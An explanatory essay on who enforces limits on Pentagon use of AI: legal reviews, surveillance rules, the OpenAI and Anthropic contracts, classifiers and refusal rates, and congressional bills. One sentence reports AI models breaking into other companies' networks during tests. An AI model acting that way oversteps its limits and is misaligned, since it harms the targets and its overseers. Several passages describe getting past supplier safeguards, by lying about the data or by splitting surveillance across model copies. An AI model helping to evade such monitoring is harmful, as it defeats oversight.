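Lawyers check a weapon and an attack separately. When a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, its lawyers must review whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding, both in coordination with the Department's general counsel. These reviews cover the weapon's intended use, not whether a particular building is a lawful target at a given time. A general-purpose model that the Department buys as office or intelligence software may never get a weapons review.

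Before an attack, staff officers typically propose a target, check the intelligence and compare the location with lists of protected sites such as hospitals. A judge advocate, a military lawyer who works with the command, advises whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander then decides. KTVZ notes that commanders must minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. A commander can reject the lawyer's advice, but deliberately attacking civilians is a crime, and military personnel must report suspected violations of the law of war up the chain of command.

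AI strains this arrangement by producing targets faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army corps that used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one every minute and a half, although many teams work at once and planners may have studied some targets for years. In the first days of that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The reports don't show that AI caused the error. But a lawyer who reviews a target relies on the same records as everyone else, and is less likely to notice an outdated record when there are many targets to review. Witnesses raised this problem at a Washington hearing in September,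 according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He may well be right, but the directive's looser wording would still permit giving them very little time to decide.

The president and the secretary can change how much oversight commanders get from above. Early in 2025 Hegseth relaxed limits on airstrikes and raids outside conventional war zones. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reported that the new directive reduced oversight from Washington and widened the range of people forces could target. In February he also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks".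 Their successors still have to apply the law of war, which a secretary cannot repeal, but they know that their predecessors were dismissed.

Outsiders usually learn of a bad strike from survivors, journalists or satellite pictures. They rarely learn what the lawyer advised.

### Data about Americans

Executive Order 12333 sets the main internal limit on military intelligence about Americans. It allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Department's procedures, set out in a 2016 manual, require an intelligence unit to have an authorised mission and a reasonable belief that the information is necessary to that mission. The unit may generally keep deliberately collected information for up to five years while it decides whether the information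 meets the standard for permanent retention. If a collection would gather an unusually large amount of information about Americans, or unusually sensitive information about them, a senior official must decide whether to allow it.

The unit's own lawyers and oversight officers enforce these rules. Staff must report "questionable" intelligence activities to a senior oversight official in the Department and to a board that advises the president. Serious violations are also reported to the congressional intelligence committees. The public mostly learns of them years later, if someone declassifies the report. The secretary can rewrite the procedures with the attorney general's agreement, and the president can amend the order alone.

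These rules are weakest for purchased data. Under the 2016 manual, information that anyone can buy is "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect than a private message. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But in January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The agency was already buying phone-location records that included data about Americans.

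The same disclosure is also the best evidence for the Department's side. The agency kept the American records apart, required special permission to search them, and had granted that permission five times in two and a half years, so its internal controls evidently had some effect. However, the agency had chosen that restriction for itself, and the public found out because a senator asked. A few approved searches are also very different from a model that continuously compares everyone's records, and a rule about who may open a database does not determine what an AI system may infer from its contents.

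NSPM-11 does not close this gap. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but the ban does not apply if buying the records is lawful and an official authorises the analysis. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of giving "lip service" to privacy law and civil liberties. The Department could answer that Congress knows agencies buy data and has chosen not to stop them, so Congress should be the one to impose any stricter limit. That answer supports leaving the decision to Congress, but it offers less reassurance to the people whose records are in the database.

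The Department's self-interest also doesn't safeguard against surveillance as it does against faulty weapons. The Department suffers when a weapon malfunctions, but critics of surveillance may fear a system that works exactly as intended.

### Inspectors general and the problem of self-interpretation

The inspector general is the Department's most independent internal watchdog. The office can audit programmes, demand documents and investigate complaints from staff, and it publishes many of its reports. A soldier who believed a unit was using a model to monitor protesters could complain to the office without going through the commander who ordered the monitoring. But the inspector general can only recommend changes. The secretary may also block an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then receive notice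 within 30 days.

These offices have become weaker since the start of 2025. President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general that January, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later held that the dismissals were illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate anyone. In May, Hegseth roughly halved the office that oversees realistic weapons testing, on which Directive 3000.09 relies. In September he announced an overhaul of the complaints process and told senior officers there would be "no more anonymous complaints". He said people had used the process to attack good officers, which can happen. But in a secret programme, the first person to notice a breach is likely to be a junior member of staff who would risk their career by reporting it.

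The most serious objection to leaving limits to the government is that the Department interprets the rules that bind it. Suppose a supplier suspects that a new use of its model is illegal, but the Department's lawyers say it is lawful, perhaps in an opinion the supplier cannot read. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the supplier has no separate promise to rely on. It could sue, but it would have to show what the Department was doing, and people under secret surveillance seldom know enough to sue either. NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Judges are also cautious about intervening. When the D.C. Circuit turned down Anthropic's request in April, it was reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Department obtains AI during a war.

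A defender of the Department would say that every institution, including an AI company, has to interpret its own rules first. In any dispute, Anthropic would have interpreted its own usage policy, with a commercial interest in the result and no duty to the public. Government lawyers can at least lose their licences for advising in bad faith, and Congress can call them to testify. This is a fair argument against giving a supplier the last word, but it does not show that the Department should have it.

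The limits also differ in how easily one side can remove them. The president's signature alone can't change a contract, but it was all NSPM-11 needed to rescind President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". That guidance had banned several uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Such tracking would generally still be illegal, so the Department can say that little has changed in that case. But an all-lawful-uses clause now permits the uses that only the guidance ruled out.

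## The case for safeguards run by the supplier

OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had refused, and argues that it gave up nothing important. It believes a limit holds better when the supplier runs the system than when the supplier has only the customer's promise. The day after signing, OpenAI published three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens on their behaviour.

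OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. It claimed its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It said other suppliers had weakened the safeguards in their models and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would run its own safety stack, keep its models in the cloud and have cleared staff on hand, so the contract would be only one of several protections.

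### What running the safeguards adds to a clause

If the commander in the earlier example told an analyst to use Claude Gov to pick protesters out of a city's phone-location records, the analyst could object by pointing to the usage policy. But if the analyst obeyed, Anthropic would probably never know. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the model might refuse the request. If it answered, a classifier might block the answer or alert OpenAI's cleared staff, who could ask what the analyst was doing. OpenAI could then update the classifier to catch similar requests. Because the model never leaves the data centre, the commander's unit could not take a copy and run it without the safeguards.

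OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Such verification would be a large improvement on a clause nobody can check, but it depends on how well classifiers detect forbidden uses. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected that the company had not explained what its safety stack contained or how its experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff.

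Tillipman (2026), though a critic of the deal, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman points out that a dispute over a clause ends months or years after the contested use, whereas a technical safeguard can stop the use as it happens. The abstract of a longer paper (Tillipman, 2026) adds that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment may restrict the Department more than the express terms Anthropic wanted.

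OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic is open to dispute. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov also had classifiers, some of which could refuse requests, and engineers who could monitor queries. The California court found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything, which is closer to OpenAI's version.

Tillipman asks what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use, and the published terms do not settle the question. They let the Department use the system for any lawful purpose, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. In his January memorandum, Hegseth demanded models free of usage policy constraints, which suggests the Department would object to such a block. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March that "you do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would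 keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Department wanted.

By that account, OpenAI's safeguards last only as long as the Department tolerates them. The president's June directive further complicated their position, because it aims to stop suppliers from blocking the military's use of a model or materially changing it without approval. If an OpenAI classifier update started blocking a lawful kind of request, the company would arguably have done both.

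### What the weapons language permits

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. The first lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as the use also fits operational requirements, the applicable law and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examined this language phrase by phrase and concluded that the added conditions barely narrow the permission. A lawful use already complies with the law, the Department decides what its operations require, and it could probably write the protocols as well. At least one State Department official read the contract the same way, writing that it permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

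The next sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". No US statute bans such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not be the same as control.

The sentence may still have a small effect. If a unit connected ChatGPT to armed drones without putting the new weapon through senior review, it would violate Department policy, and OpenAI could argue that this also breached the contract. OpenAI would have little basis for that argument once senior officials had approved the weapon, or once the deputy secretary had waived the review and the weapon had passed its tests.

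OpenAI's red line on automated decisions is limited in the same way. The contract prohibits the system from making a high-stakes decision only if existing rules already require human approval. If no rule required a person to decide which contractors' employees to bar from a base, the model could decide alone.

### What the surveillance language permits

The original surveillance terms also relied on other documents. They required the Department to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and the Department's own directives, and they prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about Americans. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* notes that all these laws were in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the government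 was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

The word "private" would also have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said on X that the Department had "no legal authority" to analyse such data at scale. She was wrong, at least by the Department's own reading of the law, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress five years earlier that it bought location data without warrants.

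After several days of criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the terms, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two new sentences. The first bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The second records the Department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

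This ban is a real improvement. An agency that legally bought phone records and asked ChatGPT to track a named American's movements for a month would still breach the contract. The ban also omits the word "mass", so as written it protects a single person, which Anthropic's red line does not clearly do. The Department had resisted similar wording only days before. Amodei told his staff that the Department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", the use that worried Anthropic most. Michael says Anthropic's wording would have stopped the Department's employees from searching LinkedIn.

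The qualifiers "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken this protection. Intelligence agencies distinguish between surveillance of a target and "incidental" collection, in which they pick up other people's data while pursuing the target. The government has long maintained that it may lawfully collect Americans' data in this way. So if an analyst asked the model to search ten million phones for the contacts of a suspected foreign spy, the Department could say that it was deliberately tracking one foreigner and that it collected Americans' data only incidentally.

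James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar qualifier about intent in March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Within months, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA routinely collected such data. A former Department official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording about intent was a "get out of jail free card".

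The contract excerpts do not define "surveillance" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Department would count compiling dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) For commercial data, this reading is hard to reconcile with the second sentence, which names the use of purchased information as a form of surveillance. It is more plausible for records the government already holds.

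The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, or merely explain the ban, in which case it could be stricter than the law. Tillipman thinks the overall structure favours the narrower reading and leaves interpretation to the Department. However, under that reading the words about purchased data would have almost no effect, because the Department considers the purchases lawful. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, so OpenAI would have a respectable argument, but the Department would have acted on its own interpretation long before a court heard it. Tillipman suggests that the contract should define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require special handling when such results appear.

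OpenAI also announced that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This would also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, the best-documented buyer of Americans' location data. But the exclusion depends on who the user is, so it would not clearly cover an intelligence officer on the staff of a combatant command, who may do much the same work.

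OpenAI did not quote any contract language for this exclusion, but wrote that the Department had "affirmed" it. Carson said he did not believe the provision was in the contract, since it would keep the models away from agencies busy with the war in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, said a real exclusion would appear in the contract and not in a tweet. Mulligan herself wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

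According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, which has long concerned American allies.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

The contract's limits rest heavily on laws and policies, so it matters which version applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that its models must stay within current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan replied that OpenAI had intended the law at signing.

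The published text does not support this. Howard and Versweyveld found no freezing clause, a provision used mostly in international investment agreements to fix the law as of the signing date. Without one, American courts take "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. The closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Savings institutions had agreed with federal regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Congress then abolished an accounting rule they depended on. The Supreme Court held that the phrase obliged them to follow new laws. They could seek damages but not keep the old rule.

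Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would bind the government, because Congress cannot sign away its power to legislate. This part of their argument is less convincing. In several of their cases, a new law prohibited something that a contract had promised. In 1906, for instance, Congress banned free railway passes, and a couple lost the lifetime passes a railroad had given them as a settlement for injuries. OpenAI worries instead that the rules will become looser. Congress would lose no power if the Department promised to keep following an old, stricter rule whenever it used one company's product. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that suppliers may restrict government use of their products if they can negotiate the restriction. The weakness in OpenAI's claim is that the parties do not seem to have written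 such a promise down.

The contract's wording on testing favours OpenAI. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, when it says that AI in weapons "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Howard and Versweyveld treat this as a description of existing policy, but a court might read it as an obligation tied to that version of the directive. Even then, only the duty to test would be fixed. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Because the parties dated one reference and not the other, a court would probably decide that the restriction changes when the policy does.

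This could soon matter, because President Trump has ordered Hegseth to update the directive. If a new version reduced the cases in which humans must be in control, OpenAI's restriction would cover fewer cases too. An unpublished clause might prevent that, but OpenAI had a strong reason to publish such a clause when its critics were asking for one.

### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI also says it is "confident" that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, partly because this "would require edge deployment", meaning the model would have to run on the weapon itself. There is much truth in that for now, because an enemy can jam a drone's connection to a distant data centre and a fast-moving weapon cannot wait for a reply. Understanding AI adds that leading models need too much computing power to run easily on a drone and are not designed for accurate real-time targeting.

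However, a model does not have to be inside a weapon to choose its target. Imagine a slow drone circling over a valley with a working connection:

1. The drone sends pictures to a data centre.
2. A model there compares the pictures with intelligence reports and picks one truck out of several.
3. Another program sends the truck's position back to the drone.
4. A small computer on board steers the drone into the truck.

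A weapon that used OpenAI's software to select and engage targets without operator intervention would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even if the software ran only in the cloud. The directive's definition does not depend on where the computer is.

Anthropic rejected a cloud-only compromise largely for this reason. According to a source in The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested during the negotiations that the Department could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic thought the difference between cloud and edge had become a matter of degree. Networks already connect drones to cloud data centres, and the military will want to keep that connection because a better model makes a drone more capable. The Atlantic's account of the talks relies on one anonymous source, but the technical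 argument doesn't depend on that source.

Cloud-only deployment is more useful for keeping the model behind OpenAI's safeguards. In the example of the truck, the pictures and answers would all pass through a system where OpenAI runs its classifiers, and repeated requests to choose targets might be fairly easy to notice. That makes the forbidden use easier to catch, which is valuable but falls short of OpenAI's assurance that the use "cannot happen".

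### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A safety stack starts with the model's own training, and the Department wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests. The contract document that The Intercept revealed in September 2026, version P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

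The Intercept asked the government whether the document was final. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant in Michael's office, said there "might be some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

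OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft and never agreed to it. The Department's denial is narrower and covers only "any active" contract with OpenAI.

Both denials may be true, since negotiations produce many drafts and an official could easily release the wrong one. But The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. Releasing that section would probably settle the question.

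"Minimal refusal" may also be less sinister than it sounds. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for a drone strike, which makes it useless to a military planner, and Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI could train a compliant model and still run classifiers around it, so the phrase does not necessarily mean "little or no safeguards", as Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, reads it. But the classifiers would then have to catch nearly everything, which would weaken OpenAI's case for a layered defence.

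### "Safety theater"

Amodei attacked OpenAI's approach within hours of the deal, in a memo to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked. He wrote that, for military purposes, such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

His reasons, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, are that a model cannot determine whether a human will check its answer before anyone fires, whether the records it is given describe Americans or foreigners, or whether customers handed over their data willingly or a broker acquired it in "sketchier ways". A user can therefore get around a refusal by lying about the data. According to Understanding AI, an agency could also do so without lying, by dividing a surveillance programme among many copies of a model so that no single copy had enough information to identify the programme.

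Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Department's business to OpenAI, and his memo called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew a backlash even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic, and Amodei apologised for it. His percentages are a guess, but his argument about missing context is sound, and it applies equally to safeguards that Anthropic builds.

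OpenAI replies that it never relied on the model alone. Its classifiers, cleared staff and contract are supposed to catch what training misses. An engineer who works alongside a unit can find out where a set of records came from in a way that a model cannot. This is reasonable, provided the engineer sees the relevant work and is willing to object.

However, OpenAI was defending safeguards it had not finished negotiating. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said on 4 March that their terms "are still being negotiated". The two sides had allowed three months to settle open questions, including technical safety mechanisms and specific deployments. Altman had already conceded that the company "shouldn't have rushed" its announcement. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI that week. She wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that surveillance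 without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Changes since March

OpenAI has announced no change to the classified terms on its page about the agreement since the surveillance language of 2 March. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it. OpenAI said then that it would join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Department officials on privacy and national security, which might lead to further changes.

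ChatGPT arrived on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal in August as a separate deployment. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the Department had asked for "all lawful uses" there too, and that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the arrangement. The safeguards OpenAI described in February were for classified systems, so they do not necessarily apply to the portal's users.

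In September OpenAI restated its position in stronger terms than the contract excerpts support. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, which he described as flat bans, including "no use of OpenAI technology" to direct autonomous weapons. But the published sentence on these weapons prohibits that use only where some other rule requires human control. OpenAI may have secured better terms that it has not released, perhaps in the oversight section that the government blacked out. A more worrying explanation, which Rozenshtein suggested in March, is that OpenAI and the Department may understand the same contract differently.

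## The case for limits set by Congress and checked by outsiders

If OpenAI and the Department do understand their contract differently, few outsiders could tell, because most of the text is secret. Some critics conclude that neither side should be responsible for upholding the limits. A supplier is unelected and has a product to sell, while the Department interprets the rules that bind it and can rewrite many of them. These critics want Congress to put the limits in statute, and people independent of both sides to check that the armed forces keep them. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues for including such measures in the annual defence bill.

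A statute would answer Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", since voters elect Congress. It would also answer much of the complaint against Hegseth, since the Department cannot amend a statute by itself. Its effectiveness would depend on its terms and on how much Congress could find out afterwards.

### Senator Warren's questions

On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The announcement's only evidence of success was that more than 1.3 million employees had used AI in five months. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to complain that Congress had not seen the terms. She wrote that the Department had disclosed only that the companies' technology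 was available for "lawful operational use". She had also asked about the Department's AI contracts in March.

Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes either side had proposed during negotiations. Answers to some of her questions would settle disputed points. She asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, and whether the agreements allow "incidental" surveillance, which OpenAI's wording about intent may permit. She also asked whether the Department had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. If it had, the Department was objecting partly to Anthropic itself, and not only to suppliers setting red lines.

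Warren also asked about the Department's use of AI, including how it decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether AI helps select targets, how anyone checks the results, and whether the Department runs AI on data it buys about Americans. She wanted to know why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model.

Warren set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers where feasible. One senator cannot compel the Department to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Republicans chair the Senate's committees. Warren argued that Congress can hardly write a law to fill the gaps in contracts it has not read. She did not allege that anyone had broken a limit.

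### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress usually legislates on military matters through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

In June 2026 several senators, nearly all Democrats, proposed firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the most detailed proposal, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 4 June. Days later the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put similar rules into its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed but also took substantial parts of Kelly's. The House committee wrote a looser version.

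| Measure | Main rule | Who checks | Exceptions | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | The Department must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 | Congress, relying on the Department's notice | Some details may go in a classified annex | In force |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | The Department must assess its major AI systems against a common framework | A team led by the Department's chief AI officer | Systems with fewer than 500 users a year, or used only for research and testing | In force; assessments due by January 2028 |
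| Kelly's bill, S. 4682 | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force | The Department's testing director | No waiver, but design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable" | Referred to committee; parts adopted in the Senate draft |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft | The same duty, plus bans on AI nuclear launch decisions and on monitoring people in the US | The testing director | The review process it would make law currently has a waiver for urgent military need | Approved in committee in June; later merged into negotiated text |
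| House committee's fiscal 2027 draft | The Department must update its directive, considering many of the same issues | The Department | Much left to its discretion | House passed its bill in July; later merged into negotiated text |

The Senate never voted on its committee's version. On 14 July only 50 senators voted to take it up, ten short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything. Congress had not enacted the June rules, and the negotiators could keep, soften or drop them, so the rules are evidence only of what a committee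 would support.

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to understand a weapon's situation, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The bill's design rules cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to software in Maven that suggests targets. Directive 3000.09 ordinarily does not cover such software.

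The certification rule is narrower and covers only weapons that can choose and attack targets "without human supervision". The testing director must approve these weapons before troops receive them. The Department could argue that the drone swarm needs no certificate because its operator supervises it by watching a screen with a recall button. A stricter lawyer would answer that the drones can still attack unsupervised. Several design rules also apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the Department could argue that they don't apply to a weapon too fast for an operator to intervene. Kelly did try to settle the dispute over missile defence. Nothing in his bill would prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

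The Senate draft would bar the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This sounds stricter than Anthropic's red line, which covers only "mass" surveillance, but Liang found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. A ban worded this briefly would leave the Department's lawyers to decide, for example, whether an analyst who searches purchased phone records is monitoring anyone.

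The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, as opposed to launching them. The House version was broader in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, where language models are already used. Even so, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* in July that Congress was leaving important gaps in civilian protection.

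### What a statute adds

Anthropic's red lines never applied to Grok or Gemini. A statute would bind the Department itself and so cover every model it uses, including models from suppliers willing to accept any work. If one company refused to support a surveillance programme, the Department could not take the programme to a competitor.

A statute also outlasts a contract and usually a presidency. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI guidance on his own, but repealing a law takes both chambers of Congress. More immediately, if Congress copied the directive's testing rules into law, even word for word, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive them. That may be the best practical argument for the Senate draft, much of which repeats existing policy.

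Congress can also require the Department to keep evidence. Under Kelly's bill, weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, along with what the operator did, so that reviewers could reconstruct an attack. Units would also report near misses to a central repository modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use for safety incidents. For example, if a program proposed a hospital as a target and an officer rejected it, the unit would report the error, whereas today the officer might tell nobody outside the unit. Operators could raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", which matters more now that Hegseth has attacked anonymous complaints. The defence committees would receive a classified briefing on the results at least twice a year, though the public might learn very little.

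Congress could also use its power against suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a defence bill that reserved a missile-defence function for federal employees and the armed forces. The provision appeared to reject a plan for companies to own the system and rent it to the Department. That plan had raised fears that a contractor might switch the system off. The bill did not apply the same rule to surveillance and targeting software such as Maven.

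### Who would enforce it

The director of operational test and evaluation, who would have the most power under these proposals, answers to the secretary, even though Congress created the post to keep testing separate from the people who develop weapons. Hegseth had already cut the office roughly in half, and Liang reports that the Department's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. An office that small would have to delay weapons for months or approve them after a hurried review. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

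Kelly's bill contains no penalty and creates no new right to sue. Congress would have to learn that the Department had fielded a weapon without a certificate before it could respond by holding hearings or withholding money.

Congress relies mainly on the Department for this information. A notice under section 1061 must explain, in unclassified form, why officials waived the directive, for which weapon and for how long. According to Lawfare, the section also gives Congress a view of the Department's legal analysis. This is clearly better than no reporting, but Congress will receive no notice if the Department's lawyers decide that a weapon never needed a waiver.

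The assessments under section 1533 have a different gap, because their threshold of 500 users could exclude dangerous systems. A targeting cell of forty people, for example, might use the most dangerous model in the Department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Department plans to assess them.

The timetable is also slow. The common framework is not due until June 2027, about a year and a half after the law passed. In the first six months, the Department fell out with Anthropic and the president issued NSPM-11. The law also told the Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was still no public sign that the committee existed. Basumallik and colleagues do not think this necessarily means anything is wrong, because the law did not require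 the Department to announce it.

### Suppliers as judges of their own products

Heidy Khlaaf's argument about conflicts of interest applies both to companies that want stronger limits and to those that accept weaker ones. All four July 2025 agreements have suppliers forecast the risks of their own future models. The justification given in the contracts is that the leading AI labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Department avoid surprises. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts have so far contained little evidence and have emphasised risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an arms race or a science-fiction machine uprising.

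Even an honest supplier can influence how much AI the Department buys, because it chooses which questions its staff study. A warning that a rival country is catching up gives the Department a reason to buy more, and a finding that the model misidentifies one building in fifty gives it a reason to buy less.

Khlaaf also cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and she doubted that such firms were fit to help build guardrails. The evidence is less one-sided than she suggests, because the companies disclosed their own failures to contain the models. The break-ins also make some of the labs' stranger forecasts harder to dismiss.

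Her alternative is independent assessment. A security-cleared team with no stake in the sale could, for instance, give a model a thousand old intelligence files in which the right answers are known, count the buildings it misidentifies, and report to Congress as well as the Department. The Department already runs comparisons of this general kind. But outside assessors would need files that only the Department holds and technical details that only the supplier knows. Either could refuse to provide them, though Congress could require both to cooperate.

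### What a lawsuit uncovered

The public knows about the risk forecasts only because The Intercept sued for the contracts, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses, but agencies may withhold classified material and trade secrets.

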